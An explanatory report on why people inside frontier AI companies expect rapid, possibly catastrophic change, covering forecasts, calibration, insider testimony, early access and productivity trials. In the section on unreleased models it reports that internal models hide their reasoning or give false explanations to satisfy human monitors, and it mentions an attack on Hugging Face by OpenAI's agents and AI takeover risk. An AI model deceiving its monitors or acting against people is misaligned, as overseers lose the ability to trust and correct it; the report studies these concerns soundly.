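# Why AI insiders expect the world to change radically, and what the expectation does to their judgement

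## What insiders expect, and who counts as an insider

Many of the people who build or test the most capable AI systems expect AI to transform or endanger human life within a few years. One of them is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published the lectures as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

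In this report, an insider is someone who builds or evaluates frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) or works closely with those who do. A frontier company is one that trains these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Anyone else who forecasts AI is an outsider, including academics in other fields, members of the public and most superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments).

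### Four claims

Christiano's warning combines four claims: that AI will advance fast, that its effects will be very large, that they may be catastrophic, and that the next few years will decide the outcome. Alarmed insiders often assert all four, and listeners tend to accept or reject them together. But each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can believe one while doubting the others.

The main recent evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. In its *Review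 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim about speed into two parts: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. People usually call that acceleration an intelligence explosion. The mechanism behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more research. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces.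 If a one-point improvement leads to enough extra research for another half point, and that half point leads to a quarter, the gains shrink each round and the total never passes two points. If each point instead leads to another point and a half, the gains grow each round. Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence that automation is near, but as only moderate evidence that the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power.

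Others expect very large effects but no explosion. Mother Jones describes critics who think AI could surpass people in many domains without runaway improvement, partly because recent gains came with huge investments of money and computing power that may not continue. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calls current capabilities impressive but disputes forecasts based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Naam argues that on real work inside OpenAI, the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmark tasks implied.

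People can also fear catastrophe without expecting it soon. Until recently, according to Mother Jones, those who feared a rogue superintelligence mostly thought it was perhaps a decade away. They have since come to expect it sooner.

The claim that the coming years are decisive is compatible with hope. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity's actions over the next year will matter greatly. He warned of losing control but strongly believes that a good future is possible if the industry leaves its default path, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. The date that matters for this claim is the point of no return that Zvi lists in *Quickly, There's No Time*, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It could come well before any visible disaster, so someone who expects disaster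 in 2035 could consistently believe that the last chance to prevent it is in 2028.

### Stated forecasts and felt expectations

In the field's jargon, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some milestone. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary and the forecast dates vary with them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that definition too strict, because robots lag behind, and also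 too loose, because a model could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote office jobs. The wording of the milestone can affect the date more than who makes the forecast. In one large survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Careful insiders therefore specify which milestone they are forecasting. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, uses the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. Less than three months later, all the forecasters thought it likely to arrive during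 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

These are stated forecasts, the probabilities or dates a person gives when asked. They usually carry a condition. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Christiano assumes the same when he gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If the companies do slow down, nobody will be able to score either forecast. Christiano told his Toronto audience that no quantitative model or set of comparable events supplies such numbers, so any figure expresses someone's subjective opinion.

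A felt expectation is how real and near the change seems to a person, and it need not match the probability they give. The Canadian journalist Paul Wells had been reading about the risks of AI, distractedly by his own account, before he heard Christiano speak. Wells (2026) writes in *Driverless* that the lectures made the matter "feel more real and urgent", but he doesn't report a change in any probability. A researcher may put even odds on AGI by 2030 and still plan her life as her parents planned theirs, while a colleague who says 10% lies awake worrying about it. When Kokotajlo announced his new dates, he added that he was scared, sad and angry, so his forecast and his feelings seem to have changed together.

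It can be hard to tell from outside which of the two has shifted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that METR's report should have surprised nobody, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Perhaps his readers had heard the companies' claim without taking it seriously. Or they may have been right to give METR's report more weight, because an outside check deserves more trust than a company's account of its own progress.

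### The circles of insiders

Some insiders can see much more than others. According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It also notes that they have been too optimistic, that they got their jobs partly because they believed in AI, and that they need to raise money.

Technical staff work with unreleased models every day. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gathered those figures from informal polls and interviews, and Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too high. Even if the estimates are right, they cover only people's own tasks, and METR estimates that the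 company's overall progress has sped up by a factor closer to two than 12. Staff who feel 12 times as productive could easily overestimate how fast the whole field is moving.

Outside safety researchers see what the companies choose to show them. METR, which has seen the most, had access between March and June 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with some nonpublic information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). For the later study of Anthropic, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with internal data. Their access included test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was also able to read both the public and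 the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about a company's systems. Everyone else still knows less than the evaluators do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions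 about acceleration, saying it could help competitors. Davidson and the AI Futures Project, who also count as outside safety researchers, drew on the published remainder for their new forecasts.

Government evaluators work for bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Sarma and colleagues list both among the organisations that already do some of the testing the field needs done outside the companies, and they want governments to fund much more of it.

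People move between these circles. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now leads an outside research group while sitting on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The data also differ between companies. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has published fuller figures about itself than METR could about Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress.

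### Inside view, outside view and calibration

Access gives insiders more detail, which lends itself to what forecasters call the inside view, or predicting from the particulars of the case. Lifland and colleagues, for example, take METR's estimate of the current speed-up, model how well AI can judge which experiments are worth running, and project that ability forward. The outside view leaves most of the particulars aside and starts from how similar cases turned out. 80,000 Hours uses a little of the outside view when it argues that progress will probably take longer than company leaders expect, though maybe only by a few years, because they have been too optimistic before.

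The outside view is hard to apply because its result depends on which past cases are treated as similar. Past predictions of human-level AI mostly failed, which suggests heavily discounting current ones, but AI researchers' recent predictions about particular tasks were often too cautious, which suggests the opposite. Christiano thinks that no suitable class of cases exists for an AI takeover, and anyone who agrees with him must rely largely on the inside view, where a mistake in the model is hard to catch.

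The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% probability and seven occur, the forecaster is calibrated on that set. If only four occur, the forecaster was overconfident, although in a sample this small some of the shortfall could be luck.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose that ten questions ask whether ten AI models will each pass a certain test by December, and that five do. Anna gives every model a 50% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which models will pass. Ben gives five models an 80% chance, and four of them pass. He gives the other five a 20% chance, and one passes. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts would have helped someone choose between the models. The Brier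 score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and Anna scores 0.25 while Ben scores 0.16.

AGI, on any one definition, will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting its arrival. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures, calls him one of the most calibrated people he has met, but Wiblin can base that judgement only on questions that have already been settled. His praise is therefore a stronger reason to listen to Christiano than to adopt his estimate of 1 in 3.

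### Why a belief's causes do not settle its truth

Insiders may expect radical change because they have seen the evidence, because the field attracts people who already expected it, because their colleagues expect it, or because their pay depends on it. Concluding from any of these causes that the belief is false would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for and against it.

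The causes of the belief do affect how much it should sway anyone else. Suppose an outsider gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some date, then hears a company leader predict that it will. If leaders would make that prediction 90% of the time when AGI was coming and 30% of the time when it was not, the prediction is three times as likely if AGI is coming. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, and the outsider's probability rises from 10% to 25%. Now suppose investors' expectations would lead nine leaders in ten to predict AGI whether or not it was coming. The prediction then carries no information, so the probability stays at 10%. It does not fall below that, because the leaders' motive is not evidence against AGI.

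Agreement among insiders needs the same treatment. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single source of their new dates, and Davidson revised his own view after reading it. Several able people have checked one another's reading of the report, which is worth something, but they have not independently measured Anthropic's progress. If METR's estimate is wrong, their forecasts are likely to be wrong together. Skeptics can also be influenced by the people around them. An economist whose colleagues would smile at the word "superintelligence" has social reasons to dismiss it, but those reasons aren't evidence about whether it is coming.

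## How insiders describe living with the expectation

In March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein described the people working on AI as a community with "an altered sense of time and consequence". Klein was describing other people's state of mind, but Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, later borrowed the phrase to describe her own.

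A month after Klein's column, Nathan Lambert gave a first-hand account in Interconnects' *Behind the curtain* (2023). He was a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, so he worked outside the frontier companies but knew people building chatbots. Everyone around him seemed "extremely motivated and extremely close to burning out", and he swung between the two himself.

Most of the strain he described came from competition. Companies announced models and products almost daily, graduate students were competing with venture-backed start-ups, and a rival could publish first at any moment. He noted that three of four recent chatbots built on Meta's Llama model had come and gone within days, and that hurried teams were skimping on evaluation.

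Lambert had also come to regard AI safety as a real problem. He had expected the worry to build slowly, as it did with climate change, but it arrived overnight, as it did with the war in Ukraine. He gave no date for AGI and no probability of catastrophe, however. A researcher whose project may be made obsolete by rivals within days will feel hurried whatever she thinks about the next decade. When staff at frontier companies describe time as compressed, they may partly be feeling the same ordinary rivalry.

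### Working fast and living slowly

Sarah wants to help reduce the risks from AI, but she doesn't mention working at a frontier company or having access to unreleased systems. Since learning of what she calls the coming AI revolution, she has lived in two worlds: a Slow World, where time is plentiful and a wasted day doesn't matter, and a Fast World, which has less than ten years left. She can stay in the Fast World for minutes or hours before her mind recoils.

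She thinks people like her should work in the Fast World and live in the Slow one, although she admits that this is a form of denial. Her main reason is how the Fast World affects her feelings for others. To be happy for a friend who gets engaged, she has to imagine the marriage lasting decades, and to grieve properly she has to imagine many years without the person who died. Thinking constantly about a deadline also tempts her to pity strangers, who start to look like swimmers fighting a tsunami they can't see. She finds that pity arrogant, since those who expect the transformation could be wrong, and she wouldn't want to feel it even if they were right. She also worries that people who think time is short will seize opportunities they would otherwise refuse.

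In *Live like you only have 10 years left*, Ruiz replied that people who hope to shape the outcome may need to live in the Fast World too, despite the drawbacks.

Sarah keeps her stated forecast but deliberately suppresses the feeling that the change is coming. Her argument doesn't depend on thinking that the change is far off. An outsider who saw only her weekends, when she has coffee in bed and rewatches the same television shows, might wrongly conclude that she doubts the forecast.

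### Jack Clark and one graph

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that as a child he was frightened by shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be a pile of clothes or a lampshade when he switched on the light. With AI, he said, the light shows real creatures. Romero (2025) quoted the speech in *On the Psychology of AI People* and called such talk the norm inside AI companies.

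By May 2026 Clark was speaking more directly about himself. In a lecture at Oxford, which he published in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he described his "uncomfortable relationship" with a single graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on more than 40 benchmarks. He said his listeners would see a bunch of lines going up, but he felt vertigo because he knew a little about what lay beneath them.

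He then described how his own use of AI changed over the same years. In the summer of 2023 he used it to check for typos. In January 2025 he asked it how to prepare for superintelligence. That May he talked to it about his discomfort with the stakes of AI development, and in August, he says, it persuaded him to go back to therapy.

Clark went on paternity leave in November 2025 and returned in late February, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. He had tried the model at home and knew it was good, but he was more impressed by how it had changed his workplace. Some colleagues had stopped writing code altogether and now spent their days giving the model tasks and checking the results.

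Clark was excited and afraid in the same lecture. He had taught an AI system to make graphs from research papers the way he does, and when he asked for 20 more, it read a few hundred papers and produced them. Watching it do weeks of his work in minutes felt "like a miracle". He also said that one could concoct plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and that slowing its development would probably be good if anyone could do it elegantly. He was struggling with the question "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?" The singularity is the point at which AI changes the world beyond recognition.

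He is planning for radical change while carrying on with ordinary life. He predicted that people and AI together would make a Nobel-winning discovery in April 2027, that autonomous companies would be earning tens of millions of dollars that November, and that AI would be designing its own successors by December 2028. He expects to make massive changes to his career in April 2027, mostly through discussions with an AI system. He has also been finding out how to encourage his toddler to read, and he still writes a newsletter that he says machines could obviously write without him.

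Clark offered his audience a choice between exploring the future and retreating from the present. That choice leaves out people who have studied the same graph closely and expect less change.

### What company staff told Jasmine Sun

Jasmine Sun, a journalist, interviews AI researchers and listens in at San Francisco house parties. She interviewed more than 50 technical researchers, economists and policy people for a New York Times essay in spring 2026, according to jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*. In June she told 80,000 Hours about her hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier companies, both friends and strangers.

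Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whatever their politics or their views on AI, had no idea. They didn't think many jobs would be left for that teenager. She says a 10% chance of AI killing everybody is also "not an uncommon belief" among researchers at these companies, but nearly all of them expected mass job losses within a few years.

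When she asked why they kept building, the most common answer was the hope that AI, if it goes well, will cure disease, make goods cheap and free people from demeaning work. Others thought somebody would build it anyway, so a worried researcher could do more good by staying. Some also wanted a financial stake before the disruption came.

A few influential people in the wider AI community told Sun they didn't much care whether humans stayed in charge. One was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things after AGI. Another was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun stresses that most people in the AI companies don't think this way.

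Her interviewer wondered how much of this was posturing. Sun agreed that some of it was, and said most people who joke about a coming "permanent underclass" don't literally believe in one. She still takes it seriously, because young workers have told her privately that the fear behind the jokes influenced where they chose to work.

Sun doubts that full automation is close. She points out that most AI researchers have only worked in software, and that most other jobs are much harder to automate. Researchers who have watched AI take over their coding may therefore expect the 17-year-old's options to disappear sooner than they will.

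### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to TheWrap (2026), which printed much of the thread, he added that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press.

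Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was hopeful about coordination. In the fuller text of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he argues that warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents have made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of development. He adds that preventing a global race might still require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

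Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes a talented mathematician who had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school but was not known as an activist. A former colleague at OpenAI called him a "normal researcher". In late 2023 he had early access to OpenAI's first reasoning model and marvelled as it worked through a tricky crossword. Superintelligence worried him, but he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if necessary. A friend argued that pretraining was dangerous and urged him to stop working on it, but he stayed. His confidence that somebody would step in may have changed more over those years than his opinion of the danger.

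Jacob Coxon feared that competition between AI companies would push teams to skip steps in overseeing their models. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, and he had been there for only four months. He also thought that people in the industry were too afraid of OpenAI and China and used that fear to justify moving faster, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

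Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

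Although Hubinger endorsed Coxon's post, the two men made different claims. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, and he gave no probability. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. Someone could put the chance at 10% by 2036 and 2% by 2030, and still agree that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030. Press coverage also made Hubinger's claim stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that by Hubinger's account Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, whereas Hubinger had said that it was not clearly on track.

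Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems whose output people cannot easily check. Posting in a personal capacity, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that concern generally rises with seniority and that many staff desperately want to slow down. He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make such an outcome less likely.

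In the week he was appointed to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Paul Christiano said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

The companies did not dispute that the risks were serious. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had always been open about them, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to an essay in which its top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that nobody was prepared for the continued rapid rise of machine intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and had earlier put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. So outsiders could already have read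 much of what Coxon said his colleagues feared in private. If insiders speak differently in private, as he describes, the difference is probably more in tone than in content.

### Insiders who do not share the dread

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future, and he condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Huang doesn't train frontier models, but he works closely with the companies that do. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had just declared the start of an "AGI era", so industry leaders can announce very large effects without predicting disaster. Nvidia profits from the growth of AI, so outsiders should discount Huang's reassurance as they would a warning from a company leader who needs to raise funds.

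Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has pushed back against pessimism about jobs. After Sun's essay came out, he argued for building AI that helps workers do more instead of replacing them. Sun doesn't think a company can choose this. An image generator that helps a senior designer sketch ideas can also do a junior designer's whole job, and the developer can't control how a customer uses it.

The researchers who told Sun they hoped for cures and abundance outnumber the people who would be content to see AI take over. They also disagree with Coxon about whether the gamble is worth taking, though some of them accept that it is a gamble. Others in the industry, often called accelerationists, think the benefits outweigh the risks and that giving more people access to powerful models would reduce the danger.

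Many calm insiders are known only through other people's descriptions. Coxon wrote that many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Perhaps they had avoided thinking about the stakes. But some may have thought about them for years and concluded that the danger was small or manageable, and both groups would look much the same to a worried colleague.

### What the testimony can show

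Romero gives three possible explanations for statements like Clark's: the speakers are marketing their products, they are right, or they are sincere but mistaken. He thinks marketing plays some part but considers it unserious to treat it as the main explanation. He presents the three as mutually exclusive, but they can overlap. A warning can be true and also attract investors. Speakers also usually make several claims at once, so Clark could be right about the speed of progress and wrong about the robots.

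Coxon's resignation is fairly good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from raising that company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness seems unlikely to make them worth more. None of this bears on whether he is right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

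Even sincere testimony is a poor guide to how common a mood is. Suppose two companies each employ 4,000 people, roughly the size Clark implies for Anthropic. At one, 40 people live in dread, and at the other, 2,000 do. If three people from each post about their fear, the public sees the same thing. People who feel calm also have less reason to post or resign publicly, and few newspapers would cover them if they did.

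Publicity also affects which of the insiders who speak are widely heard. Researchers at nonprofits that have long warned of catastrophe helped Coxon's posts draw more than 100 million views. Some AI boosters saw a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and asked friends and people in AI safety for advice afterwards. The researchers' help may explain why so many people read him, but it doesn't show that he was insincere. Some editors, by contrast, are sceptical of claims about AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, reports that when Sun writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing.

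Sun's conversations are better evidence of what ordinary staff think, because she approached researchers who had not volunteered a statement and let them speak off the record. But some were her friends, and she doesn't say how many she spoke to or how many declined. After Coxon's posts, employees at various AI companies wrote in support, and in July more than 1,000 staff had signed a petition for a way to slow development. The worry therefore extends well beyond a handful of people. Still, a person can sign such a petition out of ordinary prudence, so the number of signatures isn't a measure of how many people are distressed.

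Marks's remark about seniority is a claim about how common the concern is, and he gave no figures for it. Senior employees may worry more because they see more. The people who worried most may also have joined early and since been promoted, or Marks, who works on safety, may mostly hear from senior colleagues who also work on safety. An anonymous survey of staff at every level could establish whether the pattern exists, but explaining it would also require asking people when they joined and what they believed at the time.

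## What early access and steep trends show, and what is inferred from them

People at every level of a frontier company use models that nobody else can buy yet, and they can apply far more computing power to a single problem than an ordinary customer does. They also have the company's records of how fast its research is moving.

### How far ahead staff can see

Insiders have sometimes had access to a model about a year before the public. In late 2023, Coxon had access to OpenAI's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI released the full version, o1, in December 2024 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

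The lead in computing comes partly from money. In his newsletter *AI*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens (words and pieces of words) in about 36 hours. He estimates that someone using a $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. At the highest public prices, the run would have cost about $1,250. A university department could afford that, but it could not have bought time on the model, which had not been released.

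Internal records can change what people conclude about the pace of AI progress. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic in recent months has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who plots only the released models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included. Zvi adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it's hard to accuse them of finding what they were looking for. Outsiders did already have some evidence of a speed-up. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document Anthropic publishes about a new model) had estimated one of at least 1.5 times.

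Outsiders can't check some of what staff see. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that many employees at the two companies now question whether the most capable internal models can be released safely. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and its sources described models that hide their reasoning or give a false explanation to satisfy human monitors. In their printed replies, the companies don't dispute this. An outsider can't tell from such an account how often the models behave this way, or how hard the testers had to push them.

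### The Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof is the most clearly dated example of insiders knowing something before the public. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each.

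Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's technical staff, worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science (2026). *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he used an internal version of the model. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. By Alpöge's account in Hindustan Times, his own contribution was to replace that technique with a series of transformations applied one after another, and Claude's was to calculate how many the proof needed. He admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude contributed.

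The breakthrough came late on Sunday 15 November 2026. Alpöge messaged Dario Amodei to ask whether he could announce it, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that he released the proof on Friday 20 November, the day after the share sale. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

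Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, so people still had to compare the two and look for hidden assumptions. Hindustan Times had said this could take weeks, but it took a day. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a shared library of formal mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that the two groups ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified the work on his own computer.

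So the result was private for five days, and on the sixth outsiders had good reason to believe it. The public got the proof but not the model that had helped to find it. Outsiders had also had a hint on 6 October, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full problem. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, never thought he would see even that proved in his lifetime, and that he called Alpöge's result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

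### What a lead is worth

On 17 November, someone who had seen Alpöge's message could have won a bet on whether another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Superforecasters had put the chance at 10%, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. By the following weekend, anyone who read the news could have made the same bet.

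On a question about 2036, the same person was only a few days ahead of the public, with more than nine years still to go. Even with a full year's lead, as insiders had with the first reasoning model, nobody has seen most of the decade.

Early access can still help insiders forecast the distant future if it shows that the pace of progress has changed. Suppose the best public model gains 14 points a year on some index of ability, and staff are testing a model six months from release. If it scores 7 points above the best public model, they have learned little more than an outsider could have predicted by extending the public trend. If it scores 14 points above, progress may have doubled in speed, which would change forecasts for later years too. One model could be a fluke, so METR's longer series of internal scores is better evidence than any single impressive demonstration.

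Most people didn't expect the Riemann proof, but its implications outside mathematics are less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, said the problem had been named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI considers the possibility that the ability needed to prove such theorems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. A model might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. It can use Lean to find which step of a proof has failed, but mistakes in a wedding plan may not show up until the day itself.

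Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival draft proof with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The 900-page draft was written without AI, and they are still working through it. If it holds up, people were able to solve the problem at about the same time, and Alpöge's result will be weaker evidence that AI has moved beyond human mathematicians.

### When direct experience misleads

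Alpöge published something that strangers could check overnight, but staff often form impressions of a model without any such check. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and colleagues repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The claim depended on what mathematicians had already published, and working at OpenAI gave nobody an advantage in knowing that.

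People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, because they rarely do the same task both with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that tested this. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded their time.

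Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. On a job that takes an hour without AI, they would have worked for about 71 minutes and thought they had saved 12.

Economists predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier companies, predicted 38%. The developers' own forecasts were more accurate than either group's, but after weeks of direct experience they had lowered their estimate only from 24% to 20%.

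The trial covered only developers who knew their code unusually well, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He thought the result might be valid at the time but that citing it three months later would be a mistake.

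METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% among the returning developers and by 4% among the new ones. Both results are consistent with no effect, because the uncertainty ranges run from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase for the new ones.

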